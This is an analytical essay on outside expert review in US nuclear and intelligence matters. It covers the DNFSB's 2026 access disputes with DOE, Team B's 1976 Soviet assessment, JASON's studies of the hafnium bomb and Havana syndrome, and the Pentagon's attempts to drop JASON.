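Disputes over access grew as the board shrank. In July 2025 Summers (2025) told Congress that the department had not refused any request in the previous six months. The board's January 2026 report listed delays but no formal refusals. On 10 March senior department officials issued a memorandum of "clarifying instructions" on dealing with the board, and the field office for the former weapons test site in Nevada began citing it to withhold information (DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant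 Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026)). On 29 April Lee (2026) asked the energy secretary, Chris Wright, to grant the outstanding requests or formally refuse them. In July she told Congress of eight explicit refusals. Her letter called the denials "the most significant" in the board's history, according to a newspaper report reprinted by SRS Watch, a campaign group.

*Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the board could not get unredacted reports from senior officials, operational databases, or schedules of highly hazardous work. The schedules may matter most, because without them inspectors cannot plan to be there when the dangerous work happens. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Chronicles Concerns Regarding Lack of Access* (2026) adds that the department had withheld safety standards it was still revising.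 Congress requires the board to review those standards, and the administration was considering loosening some of them.

The department argues that some of these matters lie outside the board's jurisdiction. The board has the better case on a plain reading of the law, which lets the board judge what it needs. But the board may ask only for what its responsibilities require, and people can dispute where those end. No court seems to have settled the question.

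The vacancies on the board probably did more to make refusal easier than to make the department want to refuse. The formal refusals came after the board had been without a quorum for a year, but the department had also tried to restrict access in 2018, when the board had four members, and in 2026 it was under pressure to produce more pits and relax safety rules. In July the board also stopped publishing many of its routine site reports, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026), so the public now has less information for judging the dispute.

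### A panel or a standing board

The 1990 panel worked much faster than the board usually does. It delivered a broad review of the arsenal, with public and secret sections, the same year the SRAM-A became a scandal. It had no staff to recruit and no future relationship with the departments to protect. A panel is a good way to get an authoritative answer to an urgent question, especially when officials already know most of the facts but disagree about what to do.

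Access by invitation worked in 1990 because the energy secretary supported the review and the problem was already public. A panel that asked for the same data in 2026 might well have received nothing. The board's legal right did not stop the department from refusing its requests, but it made the refusals visible. Lee could list the eight requests for Congress and cite the law that the department appeared to be breaking, whereas the Jasons have no such law.

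The board's greatest advantage is that it is permanent. The Clark, Moe and Drell groups made overlapping complaints between 1985 and 1990, and each had to rely on others to act on them. The board could return to Los Alamos and check the laboratory's calculations. When Congress failed to pass a budget for fiscal 2026 on time, the department furloughed most of NNSA's federal staff while contractors continued nuclear work, and the board's engineers kept overseeing the contractors (DNFSB (2026)). The Drell panel seems to have understood this advantage, since it mainly proposed permanent red teams and a permanent committee.

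A standing body has problems that a short-lived panel mostly avoids. GAO reports that quarrels among the board's members had damaged its effectiveness, though it had since dealt with most of the problems. A president can also disable a board without abolishing it, by leaving enough seats vacant. Lee's term ends in October 2027, and the exception that lets a member stay on to preserve a quorum does not apply while the board lacks one. Unless the president nominates new members and the Senate confirms them before then, the board will still have inspectors at the weapons sites but no members.

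## Outside review of intelligence and weapon claims

Officials sometimes ask cleared outsiders to review a claim when they cannot agree on whether it is true. In 1976, a group known as Team B, whose members were chosen for their opinions, reviewed the claim that the intelligence agencies had been underestimating the Soviet Union. JASON, which chooses its own members, reviewed two later claims. The first, in 1999, was that x-rays could release the energy stored in a form of the metal hafnium fast enough to make a bomb. The second, in 2018, was that someone had used a hidden weapon on American diplomats in Cuba.

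### How Team B came about

American intelligence agencies pool their judgments in National Intelligence Estimates. In the 1970s one of the most important was the yearly estimate of Soviet long-range nuclear forces, which influenced both weapons spending and arms talks. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent people from outside the agencies, thought this estimate understated the Soviet threat. In August 1975 its chairman proposed to President Ford that somebody else analyze the same secret data. William Colby, who ran the CIA and was responsible for the estimates, put the board off. The board tried again in April 1976, and Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed.

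The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) that board members took an active part in choosing the outsiders. Three members had examined the estimates for the board, including Edward Teller, who had urged the hydrogen bomb program in 1949, and John Foster, who had defended Nixon's missile defense.

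The outsiders formed three panels. According to *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*, a critical profile by Militarist Monitor, one studied Soviet defenses against low-flying aircraft, one the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and one the Soviet leaders' goals. "Team B" usually refers to the panel on goals, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. It included two retired generals, and its advisers included the former Pentagon official Paul Nitze. According to the minutes in CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), Pipes was still hoping to recruit Nitze when the panel first met on 18 August.

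In *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B wrote that its members were "deliberately selected" from experts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. Their task was to find out whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the agencies' estimates suggested. They had twelve weeks, which they admitted was not enough.

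### What Team B claimed

Team B's main complaint was that the people who wrote the estimates trusted "hard" data, such as satellite photographs and intercepted signals, and neglected "soft" data, such as what Soviet officers wrote about strategy. Estimators can learn from hard data how many missiles a country has, but seldom why it wants them. Team B believed the estimators had filled this gap by assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, a mistake it called mirror-imaging. Most American officials considered nuclear war suicidal, so the estimators assumed that the Soviets also wanted only enough weapons to deter an attack.

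Team B concluded instead that Soviet leaders wanted superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It cited their civil defense program, their military doctrine, and more than 700 military sites built to withstand nuclear attack. It also warned that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

Team B's arguments about particular weapons were uneven. The CIA thought the Soviets had built their new Backfire bomber for targets in Europe and China. Team B conceded that considerable evidence supported this, including the small Soviet fleet of tanker aircraft and the short practice flights. But it argued that every Backfire seen so far carried a refueling probe, and that the United States counted its own FB-111 as a strategic bomber despite its shorter unrefueled range. The FB-111 comparison was an odd argument from a group that objected to mirror-imaging. Team B also expected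 the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984.

Team B's argument about submarines was worse. The Soviets had spent heavily on ways of detecting submarines without sound, but American intelligence had seen no working system. Team B found this difficult to understand and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one, which treated the lack of evidence for a system as evidence that it existed. The panel admitted that it had not seen much of the evidence, which the Navy had withheld, and called for a new review by scientists of "indisputable neutrality", a standard nobody had applied in choosing Team B.

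### How the claims held up

The first assessment came from inside the intelligence agencies. CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a staff draft from February of that year, complained that Team B's alternative view was "asserted, not documented". But after reviewing the estimates since 1960, the staff found much of the criticism justified. Estimators in the 1960s had wrongly expected the Soviets to be satisfied with rough equality in missiles, although Soviet writings available at the time pointed to a different policy. The staff rejected the suggestion that the estimators had shaded their judgments to please policymakers, and thought the errors came from ordinary causes, such as projecting visible missile programs and assuming that the building would then stop.

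Team B's forecasts did badly. The Soviet Union had about 235 Backfire bombers in 1984, less than half the number the panel had expected. Nothing made public since suggests that the Soviets could track American missile submarines across the open ocean. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes the Cold War historian Raymond Garthoff, who later wrote that virtually all of the panel's criticisms "proved to be wrong". That is too sweeping, given how much the intelligence staff had conceded about the 1960s. But in 1989 the CIA reviewed its own forecasts from 1974 to 1986 and found they had consistently overstated how fast the Soviets would modernize their long-range forces. The estimates that Team B attacked as complacent were therefore already too high on that measure.

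Team B was more convincing about the previous decade than about the next one. Its members correctly saw that the estimators had missed a buildup, and assumed the next error would also be an underestimate.

### The case for Team B

Two members of the Senate committee defended the exercise. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to pick people who disagreed with the estimators, since the purpose was to learn why the estimators had been wrong. He added that a similar exercise in 1962 might have called for skeptics of the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. He also warned that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call its members biased. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the quality of both sides' work while refusing to say which side was right about the Soviets, which he thought was logically impossible. He wanted separate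 teams, each making the best case the evidence allowed.

Team B still has admirers. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of Team B's report, blames weaknesses in current American assessments of adversaries on some of the same analytical mistakes the report criticized.

Wallop was right that a review group's accuracy matters more than the balance of its membership. Moynihan proposed a good test of accuracy, which was how well each side had explained and predicted events. In early 1978 he thought Team B was ahead, but by the mid-1980s it had fallen behind on the same test.

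The committee considered outside criticism of the estimates legitimate but thought the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome on Soviet objectives. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. The committee had more praise for the panels on air defense and missile accuracy, where both sides gave ground and the outsiders clearly helped. Paul Warnke, an arms control official, argued in a passage quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* that outsiders might usefully evaluate Soviet capabilities, but that "independent" analysis of Soviet objectives was impractical. Analysts can work out a missile's accuracy from its test flights, but no comparable measurement could have shown what Soviet leaders wanted.

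A team of advocates can still be useful if its readers know that it was told to argue one side. Most people who read about the panel in the press did not know this. Someone leaked its conclusions, and *The New York Times* published them on 26 December 1976, between a presidential election and an inauguration. The agencies had also sent fairly junior analysts to debate Pipes and his colleagues, so the panel may have won some arguments because its members were more senior. The obvious remedy would have been another panel of people who thought the estimates exaggerated the threat. That panel would probably have been closer to the truth, at least on the rate of modernization.

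### The hafnium bomb

An isomer is an atomic nucleus that holds extra energy for a relatively long time before releasing it. The isomer hafnium-178m2 has a half-life of 31 years and stores about 2.4 million electronvolts per nucleus, or roughly 300,000 times the energy of TNT by weight. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's most speculative research, used a lower figure of 10,000 times. In a letter that POGO quotes, the physicist Peter Zimmerman recalled that backers of a hafnium bomb promised the power of a small atomic bomb in a weapon the size of a hand grenade.

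Left alone, the hafnium releases its energy as gamma rays over decades, but a bomb would have to release it all at once. In 1999 a group led by Carl Collins at the University of Texas at Dallas reported that x-rays from a dental machine made the isomer decay slightly faster. The idea was that an x-ray carrying tens of thousands of electronvolts would lift a nucleus to a slightly higher state, from which it would quickly fall and release the full 2.4 million.

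A nucleus's cross section describes how likely it is to absorb a passing x-ray. According to Physics Today's *Conflicting results on a long-lived nuclear isomer of hafnium have wider implications*, the reported results implied a cross section a million times larger than accepted theory predicts. Some commentators left open a small possibility that the electrons around the nucleus were somehow passing the x-rays' energy to it. The reviewer in Physics Today's *Imaginary Weapons* thought that, even with a working trigger, producing enough of the isomer would be "horrendously expensive".

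Zimmerman was then chief scientist of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the State Department absorbed in 1999. In APS's *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*, he writes that he expected the idea to fail but did not want to become the "Stanford Hooper of hafnium", a reference to the Navy officer remembered for dismissing Enrico Fermi's attempt to interest the Navy in atomic energy in 1939. So Zimmerman asked JASON to check his instinct. The State Department could afford only a token payment, which he later put at $20,000, while a JASON report usually cost about half a million dollars. Steven Koonin, a nuclear theorist at Caltech, led the review in 1999. In Zimmerman's words, the reviewers found "fatal flaws".

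The department's officials immediately asked him why arms controllers were involved in a fight over DARPA's budget. The question was fair, but arms controllers had a reasonable interest because a new kind of nuclear explosive could have undermined treaties written for the old kinds. DARPA was also funding JASON at the time, so the Jasons were criticizing, for a customer outside the Pentagon, an idea that their main funder went on to support.

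### How much the $20,000 bought

In his 2019 letter, Zimmerman wrote that Congress killed the program soon after the review and saved at least tens of millions of dollars. But the review took place in 1999, and AIP's *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research* (2004) reports that the House and Senate committees turned down a $4.0 million request for fiscal 2005 five years later, in June 2004. The House committee said it was especially skeptical of paying to produce the isomer before anyone had shown how to trigger it.

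Meanwhile, DARPA put millions into hafnium experiments despite the JASON review, according to Damn Interesting's *Half Science and Hafnium Bombs*, a popular account and not a strong source. It also describes tests in which scientists at Argonne, an Energy Department laboratory, saw no extra gamma rays. Collins blamed their x-ray source. They repeated the experiment within the limits he had set and again saw none. *Superbomb* (2006), an article on Military.com, says that many other researchers, some hired by DARPA itself, concluded that the Texas experiments were flawed. It adds that the Air Force and Army were still funding some isomer research in 2006, though none of it for a bomb, and mentions a rumor that the Energy Department was paying for further hafnium reviews.

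By 2004, the committees could rely on failed experiments as well as JASON's review. The review probably helped, because it gave skeptics an authoritative opinion years before most of the other evidence existed, but Congress might well have refused the money without it. The savings are also hard to check. Zimmerman has estimated that $40 million was at stake, but the committees refused a tenth of that, for one year.

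The delay occurred because Zimmerman could oppose the project but had no authority over DARPA, which had not asked for the review and did not have to answer it. A customer who does not control a program can ask advisers a blunt question about it but may be unable to do much with the answer. The finding began to have an effect once it supported people who controlled the budget.

### Crickets in Havana

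Beginning in late 2016, Americans posted to the embassy in Havana reported strange sounds or sensations of pressure, followed by headaches, dizziness and trouble concentrating. The condition became known as Havana syndrome. Many officials suspected a weapon that used sound or microwaves. In 2018 the State Department asked JASON to quickly assess what might have produced the noises and how to protect its staff. JASON finished its secret report, *Acoustic Signals and Physiological Effects on U.S. Diplomats in Cuba*, that November.

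The Jasons first had to decide whether the noise was sound traveling through the air. In the Frey effect, pulses of microwaves make a person hear clicks or buzzing by slightly heating tissue in the head, which sends a pressure wave to the inner ear. A microphone would not pick this up because it makes no sound in the air, but eight recordings existed. The Jasons concentrated on two phone videos that one embassy employee had made at home, and they interviewed an employee who had experienced such an event.

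The videos suggested that the noise was ordinary sound. The employee said the recordings matched what they had heard, and the phone picked up the noise at a level comparable to a speaking voice. Opening and closing the back door affected the noise, which was audible from the living room to the kitchen and seemed to spread out from the door, unlike the narrow beams others had described. The employee had also made a video call during the noise, and the television and lights had worked normally. Radio waves could explain all this only if they imitated the same sound in a person's head and in a phone's circuits, which JASON judged highly unlikely.

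The Jasons then tried to identify what had made the sound. When they plotted the recordings' power against frequency, they saw evenly spaced peaks, a pattern that a regular train of pulses produces. The gap between peaks equals the pulse rate, so an insect making 200 pulses a second would produce peaks 200 hertz apart. In the Cuban recordings, the pulse rate differed from one recording to another and drifted irregularly over a few seconds. The Jasons concluded, with medium confidence, that no electronic timer was producing the pulses.

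The Jasons then compared the recordings with insect calls they found online. Most matched poorly. The Indies short-tailed cricket, which lives in Cuba, matched in fine detail once they allowed for echoes inside a room. A katydid, a relative of the cricket, matched less well. The Jasons also considered worn bearings in a machine, such as the vibrators builders use to settle wet concrete, but had less confidence in that explanation.

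The crickets explain the recordings but not the illnesses. The sounds were too quiet to cause lasting harm, and the Jasons knew of only one case in which someone was recording when the symptoms began. They accepted that the patients' suffering was real and thought psychological effects might explain important parts of it. They also could not rule out that an adversary had played the sounds to disguise some other way of making people ill.

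In January 2019, two biologists without clearances reached the same answer about the noise. Stubbs and Montealegre-Z (2019), of Berkeley and the University of Lincoln, attributed a recording released by the Associated Press to the same cricket. Their check was not fully independent, because the Jasons thank Alexander Stubbs in a footnote for his help with the insects. But it means that the most famous finding in the secret report did not depend on secret data.

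### A report that few people saw

BuzzFeed News obtained the 2018 report under the Freedom of Information Act and published it in September 2021, almost three years after JASON finished it. In 2020 a National Academies of Sciences panel, also working for the State Department, had concluded that pulsed radio energy was the "most plausible" explanation for some of the cases. The academies told BuzzFeed News that the panel had never received JASON's report, and the department would not explain why. A senior Biden administration official said that JASON's study had "not informed our response" and that a new panel with full access to the government's information was at work.

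The panel might have kept its conclusion even if it had read JASON's study. James Lin, a biomedical engineer at the University of Illinois who favors the microwave explanation, told BuzzFeed News that a recorder cannot pick up microwave sound, so the recordings could not have come from real cases. His objection is sound as far as it goes, since some people's recordings of crickets would not show whether microwaves had harmed others. But it also means that the recordings, which had helped convince the public that there was a weapon, were no evidence for one.

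The Nation's *The Secrets of the So-Called “Havana Syndrome”* made a different objection to the press coverage. It pointed out that officials had blacked out about 80 percent of the 98 pages and argued that the readable part did not support headlines such as one announcing that microwaves had not caused the syndrome. That headline did go too far, but the readable part includes JASON's finding that no plausible single source of energy, whether radio waves or sound, could have caused both the recordings and the medical effects.

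### JASON's second study

By 2021 nearly 200 federal employees and relatives around the world had reported such incidents. The State Department gave JASON its case files and asked it to consider every mechanism that might explain them. JASON's report, *An Analysis of Data and Hypotheses Related to the Embassy Incidents* (2022), was first completed in October 2021 and became public in February 2022 without its classified appendices.

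The Jasons found natural and credible explanations for all but 20 to 30 of the cases. They used the remaining cases to list what a weapon would have to do. Its energy would have to pass through walls from tens of meters away, affect an area no bigger than a room, come from equipment that someone could move and hide, cause symptoms at once, and leave lasting damage. They ruled out sound of any pitch, ionizing radiation such as x-rays, and radio waves below 500 megahertz or above 30 gigahertz. Short pulses of radio waves between those limits remained possible but unlikely, because nobody had established how they could do lasting harm to the brain without heating the skin.

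The second study weakened an argument from the first. In 2018 the Jasons had noted that the employee's electronics kept working. They now wrote that short pulses below about 25 watts per square centimeter might not disturb modern devices, so working electronics ruled out some possibilities but not all of them.

JASON found "no compelling evidence" of traumatic brain injury after the National Institutes of Health (NIH) showed it preliminary results for 65 people. Accounts of the study often misreport this as no compelling evidence of an attack. JASON wrote that it was "not possible to conclude at this time" that the events were deliberate and had caused physical harm. It could not rule out harassment with unpleasant sounds or pressure, which might make people ill through stress.

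The Jasons saw only group totals of the medical results, not patient records, and explained why such data could mislead in either direction. Doctors had few suitable people to compare the patients with and had given each patient many tests without a clear hypothesis. A healthy person who takes 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^20). The Jasons wanted a standard questionnaire, medical tests before people went abroad, and radio sensors at selected posts.

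### What patients and other panels objected

Many patients believe that a weapon injured them. CBS News interviewed one man from the original Havana group who was blind in one eye and struggled with his balance. David Relman of Stanford, who had led the National Academies panel, told CBS that his investigators had found clear evidence of injury to the parts of the ear and brain that govern hearing and balance. At a Belfer Center event, former CIA officer Paul Kolbe said doctors at Walter Reed, a military hospital, had formally diagnosed many of the affected officials with traumatic brain injury.

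Other official reviews reached different conclusions in early 2022. According to the encyclopedia article *Havana syndrome*, the CIA's interim assessment excluded foreign involvement in 976 of 1,000 cases, while the administration's expert panel found that stress could not explain some of the incidents and that radio waves might explain some injuries. These conclusions are compatible because the CIA counted all the cases and the panel concentrated on a small group of puzzling ones, but officials still had no agreed explanation for that group.

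NIH researchers published fuller results in 2024 and found no significant differences between patients' brain scans and those of comparable people. That supported JASON's reading of the early data. But NIH ended the research later that year after an internal review found that people outside NIH had pressured some patients to take part. This gave patients another reason to distrust the research.

The intelligence agencies judged in March 2023 that a foreign adversary was very unlikely to be responsible. In January 2025 most of them still thought so, but two gave roughly even odds that a foreign actor had at least developed a device that could have harmed a few of the victims. In January 2026 reporters disclosed that the Pentagon had bought a device that emits pulsed radio waves and had been testing it for more than a year. A working device would weaken JASON's doubts about whether someone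 could hide the equipment, though it would not show that anyone had used it in Havana. As of late 2026, the cause of the hardest cases still appears unsettled on the public evidence. The cricket identification has held up better than any of the explanations for the illnesses.

### Opinions, peers and customers

Having a customer outside the program does not guarantee a fair review. Zimmerman did not run DARPA, and the board that set up Team B did not write the estimates it wanted reviewed, but they handled their own opinions differently. Zimmerman thought the hafnium bomb was nonsense and paid people he could not appoint to tell him if he was wrong, so he would have learned something from either answer. The board thought the estimates were too mild, helped choose people who agreed, and asked them whether a case could be made for that view.

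Because JASON's members are elected by their peers, the State Department could not choose ones who believed in a weapon or who doubted it, but the group still did not represent every relevant field. The Jasons began with physics and asked what a weapon could deliver, while Relman's panel at the academies began with the patients and asked what could produce their symptoms. It is not surprising that they weighed the microwave theory differently. The two groups would have been more useful if they could have criticized each other's work, but the department kept JASON's report from Relman's panel. American University describes the same problem across the investigation, with each agency holding its own data and some civilian scientists lacking clearances.

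The State Department was also a less detached customer for the Havana studies than it had been for the hafnium review. It had sent the patients to Cuba, was responsible for their care, and had to decide how to treat the Cuban government. The administration could set aside a study that did not match its understanding of the incidents, and the public could not ask why for three years.

Officials can get more from such a review if they ask for it before committing themselves. In 2008 intelligence staff asked JASON whether high-frequency gravitational waves, faint ripples in space, could threaten national security. According to the Federation of American Scientists' list of JASON studies, the Jasons answered that the proposed uses were "fundamentally wrong" and that there could be no threat. They added that independent scientists should generally vet such hypothetical threats.

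## The Pentagon's attempts to end JASON, and its advisers since

The Pentagon has tried to cut JASON off twice, in 2002 and in 2019. Both times another office began sponsoring the group within a few months, and it is still at work in 2026. The first dispute arose because the sponsor wanted to choose some of the members. The officials behind the second never fully explained it, so their motives can only be inferred from the order of events and the money involved. The Pentagon also picks some advisers itself, and it set up two new groups of them in 2026.

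### Three names in 2002

At the start of 2002, DARPA held JASON's contract, under which it ordered its own studies and let other agencies pay for theirs. DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, wanted JASON to admit three people DARPA had picked. JASON refused because its members had always chosen new members themselves, and DARPA ended the relationship.

DARPA could reasonably have asked JASON for expertise it lacked, such as more computer scientists, and let JASON choose the people. Physicists still made up half the membership nine years later. But had JASON accepted the three people DARPA named, they would have owed their seats to a sponsor. Three members could not have outvoted several dozen others, but they could have had more influence in the small teams that do JASON's work. Other agencies that used JASON would have had to wonder whether the three reported to DARPA, and DARPA's next director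 could have sent three more.

DARPA also kept funding hafnium experiments after JASON found fatal flaws in the idea behind them in 1999, but no public evidence links that review to DARPA's break with JASON.

Representative Rush Holt of New Jersey, a physicist, took up JASON's cause, and the office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, which ranked above DARPA, took over the contract. JASON had kept its rule about members, but it still depended on a single Pentagon office for access to all its customers. In 2018 Michael Griffin, a former head of NASA, became the first under secretary of defense for research and engineering and inherited JASON's contract.

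### March to May 2019

The way JASON's contract worked allowed one office to nearly close a group that agencies across the government used. An unnamed official explained the arrangement to Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*. The Pentagon had an umbrella contract with MITRE, under which work happens only when an agency that wants a study adds a task order, in effect a small contract of its own. MITRE and the Jasons then work under that order. Without the umbrella contract, the agencies have nothing to attach their orders to.

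The five-year umbrella contract was due to expire on 31 March 2019. In November 2018 the Pentagon began to replace it with a nearly identical one, asking for bids and planning to announce a winner in mid-March. On 28 March, three days before the old contract expired, the Pentagon canceled the competition and said it would not award a new contract. It told MITRE to finish JASON's work by 30 April. In place of the umbrella, it offered a contract for a single study, which other agencies could not use.

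Those agencies included the CIA, the National Reconnaissance Office, the Census Bureau and the Department of Health and Human Services. NNSA was probably the most exposed. According to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Cans JASON Even As Group Works Three Studies For NNSA*, the agency was planning or considering studies of the cybersecurity of operating equipment, the detection of nuclear explosions, and the aging of plutonium.

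The public learned of the cancellation twelve days later, on 9 April, at a hearing of the House subcommittee on strategic forces. Its chairman, Jim Cooper of Tennessee, asked NNSA's administrator, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, whether she knew that the Pentagon had "summarily terminated" the contract. NNSA had three studies at stake, but she knew only that the Pentagon had taken some action, and she had asked her staff to find out more.

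The Pentagon said that it now needed only one study and that a smaller contract made better economic sense. Griffin did not comment publicly, and Aftergood reported that Griffin's office "would not answer any questions or discuss the matter". The official who had described the contract did not know the reason for the decision.

By 25 April, five days before MITRE's deadline, NNSA had posted a notice that it would take over the contract. On 3 May senators and representatives from both parties wrote to the acting defense secretary, warning that the cancellation could deprive the Pentagon and other agencies of "sober and sound advice", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). They pointed out that NNSA had covered only the coming year, and they wanted a permanent home for JASON in Griffin's office, the Pentagon's acquisition office or NNSA.

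NNSA signed a $5 million deal in June. It wanted the studies, and probably also the credibility that JASON's name gives to a judgment about warheads. The deal rescued JASON, so its members had some reason to be grateful to NNSA when they were about to assess the agency's plutonium research.

### Orders without money

In December 2019 Congress passed the law that protects JASON today. It directs the Pentagon to consult JASON on subjects beyond warheads and radar, including "existential and technologically-amplified threats to national security" (quoted by FAS).

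The law did not provide any money, and the Pentagon then requested none for JASON in its fiscal 2021 budget. The House added $3 million to cover the group's overhead, and that year's defense authorization act included it. The act only permitted the spending, since a separate appropriations act supplies the money. A department can obey an order to consult a group while leaving it unfunded, and the Pentagon seems to have come close to doing so.

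Meanwhile, NNSA kept JASON going by extending the group's contract for up to a year while the Pentagon worked to restore the old arrangement, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*. Levinson's *Pentagon's Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition* dates an extension worth up to $10.4 million to January 2020.

In late November 2020 the Pentagon announced a new competition, open only to nonprofits and federally funded research centers. The winner needed a facility cleared for top secret work. MITRE received the contract in February 2021, almost two years after Griffin's office had refused to award one. The Jasons had worked throughout that period on short extensions, so no agency could be sure of having them for the next summer's study.

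### Cost, resentment or neglect

The cost explanation has some merit. The umbrella contract is free to sign, and the Pentagon committed no funds when it made the 2021 award, according to the notice in Defense Daily. But JASON needs staff, secure rooms and travel whether it writes one report or fifteen. If its overhead was about $3 million a year, as the House's figure suggests, that would average $200,000 to $250,000 per report over 12 to 15 reports. An official who counted only the Pentagon's own single study would assign the full $3 million to that one report.

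The saving was still tiny. Levinson calculates that spending on JASON averaged $6.6 million a year from fiscal 2014, about one dollar in every 100,000 that the Pentagon spent in 2019. He also found that the Pentagon supplied all the recorded money through fiscal 2018. Some of that money probably came from other agencies, since the Agriculture Department sponsored a study in 2016 and agencies often send their money to whichever office holds the contract. If the Pentagon was paying for everybody, it stood to save more, though still less than the price of one fighter aircraft.

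The timing also makes it hard to believe that the Pentagon planned this in advance to save money. It had spent four months choosing a contractor for the next five years. If officials had expected to need only one study, they could have said so in November. The Pentagon stopped when the award was due, which suggests that a senior person looked at the contract only when it needed approval, and then refused. FAS likewise says Griffin "abruptly" declined to renew it.

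A more troubling possibility is that Griffin wanted to be rid of critics, and the circumstances give this some support. The Navy had recently ended its long-standing research advisory committee, and Aftergood saw the two decisions as part of a wider effort by agencies to limit independent advice. Griffin had helped run the missile defense program around 1990, and in 2010 JASON had told Congress that the program's later tests were often too easy. He may also have had an old grievance, since *Science* magazine reported in June 2019 that the Jasons had once judged Brilliant Pebbles unsound.

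That last argument fails, because the Jasons' 1989 report had encouraged research on Brilliant Pebbles. There is also no public evidence that any JASON study from 2018 or 2019 had angered Griffin or his staff. His office offered to buy one more study, which someone seeking revenge would have had little reason to do, although it may have made the offer to look reasonable.

The evidence fits neglect better than cost or resentment. Griffin ran a new office with its own priorities, and he had not chosen JASON. He bore part of the cost of keeping it, while much of the benefit went to spies, census officials and weapons engineers elsewhere. Neglect would explain why nobody had properly briefed NNSA, why one study seemed enough, and why the department requested no money for JASON even after Congress had told it to use the group. In May 2019 FAS thought it would be "pointless to compel continued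 sponsorship" by an office indifferent to JASON's work.

Later events also fit this explanation. The Pentagon held its new competition after Griffin had left, and the 2021 award notice placed JASON under the acquisition office, one of the offices lawmakers had suggested. (The procurement database HigherGov lists the research office as the awarding office, so it is unclear which office was in charge.) But Congress's order also came between the refusal and the new contract, and the Pentagon was already trying to restore the arrangement while Griffin was there, so his departure may have mattered less than the order.

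Most likely, then, a senior official who saw little use in JASON declined to keep paying for it, and the department gave cost as its reason because that was true, though incomplete. Resentment may have played a part. Griffin might have settled that question with a statement in April 2019, but he stayed silent.

### JASON in 2026

JASON is still active, and MITRE still administers it under the 2021 contract. In May 2026 the Pentagon began the search for a successor contract with a notice, reproduced by HigherGov, in which it put the membership at about 70. This agrees with the larger of the older estimates. The contractor must arrange at least four meetings a year, of which the summer session is the longest. According to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026), the contractor must also run a secure facility and manage clearances for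 the most restricted compartments.

Agencies have ordered $52.3 million of work under the contract, according to HigherGov, which is several million dollars above its original ceiling. In March 2026 the Pentagon published a justification for raising the ceiling (GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026)). The orders described in the database concern space systems, unusual sensors, pulsed power and plutonium, among other subjects. Because they come from several agencies, they do not prove that the Pentagon was wrong in 2019 when it said it needed only one study, but they do make a general collapse in demand look unlikely.

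JASON's legal position after the summer of 2026 is less certain. The Pentagon extended the period for placing new orders from 31 March to 27 August, and no successor contract appears to be public as of early December. Even without one, JASON would not have to close immediately, because the current order for program management runs until 28 February 2027. HigherGov estimates that this order pays for the equivalent of 38 full-time staff. Studies ordered before the August deadline can presumably continue too. But if there is no successor contract, agencies have had no ordinary way to ask JASON a new question since that deadline.

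There is no sign that the Pentagon intends to end the arrangement. It would have to tell Congress 180 days beforehand, and in May it was looking for a new contractor to keep the arrangement going. Late contracts are common in government, but JASON nearly ended at this stage in 2019, when its old contract was running out and a new one had yet to be signed.

JASON's most recent public report appears to be the summary on plutonium aging, dated 25 March 2026. The copy that NNSA provided on 15 July showed JASON's name and the date, but NNSA had blacked out the findings and recommendations. The full text followed in August. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) called this a win for transparency over an agency that had tried to withhold an unclassified document.

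NNSA had relied on a Freedom of Information Act exemption for an agency's internal deliberations. In 2019 the Agriculture Department used the same argument to withhold a JASON report on estimating crop production, and DARPA used it, together with export controls, to withhold one called "Counterspace". None of the three reports was classified. This leaves the Jasons in an odd legal position. In practice they are outsiders under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), so they work without a charter or public meetings, but an agency can withhold their reports as its own internal deliberations. Both rules help keep the work from the public, but only the Jasons' position under FACA also protects them from their sponsors.

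Congress has been JASON's main protector, but it may find the group harder to reach. According to a report that appeared beside Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities 'Have Been Entirely Opaque,' Judge Says* in late 2026, President Trump had directed federal contractors to notify the White House of requests from Congress about their work and to work with the White House on those requests. MITRE is a federal contractor, so if a committee asked it what the Jasons had found about a secret program, the question might now reach the White House first. The committee could still ask the agency or the Jasons themselves.

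### Boards that the Pentagon appoints

A defense secretary who dislikes an ordinary advisory board can replace its members and keep the board. In early 2021 Lloyd Austin ended the terms of several hundred people on the department's boards, after the outgoing Trump administration had put political allies on some of them. FAS had objected to those appointments, which included seats on the Defense Business Board, and contrasted them with JASON, whose members no administration can appoint. This independence is an advantage, but it also makes disputes with sponsors dangerous for JASON, because an unhappy sponsor can only accept the members or stop funding the group.

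In 2026 the Pentagon replaced the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board with a single Science, Technology, and Innovation Board. The Defense Science Board dated from 1956, and its panels had judged missile defense more than once. Defense Secretary Ashton Carter had created the Defense Innovation Board in 2016 to bring Silicon Valley's methods into the Pentagon. Its first chairman was Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company.

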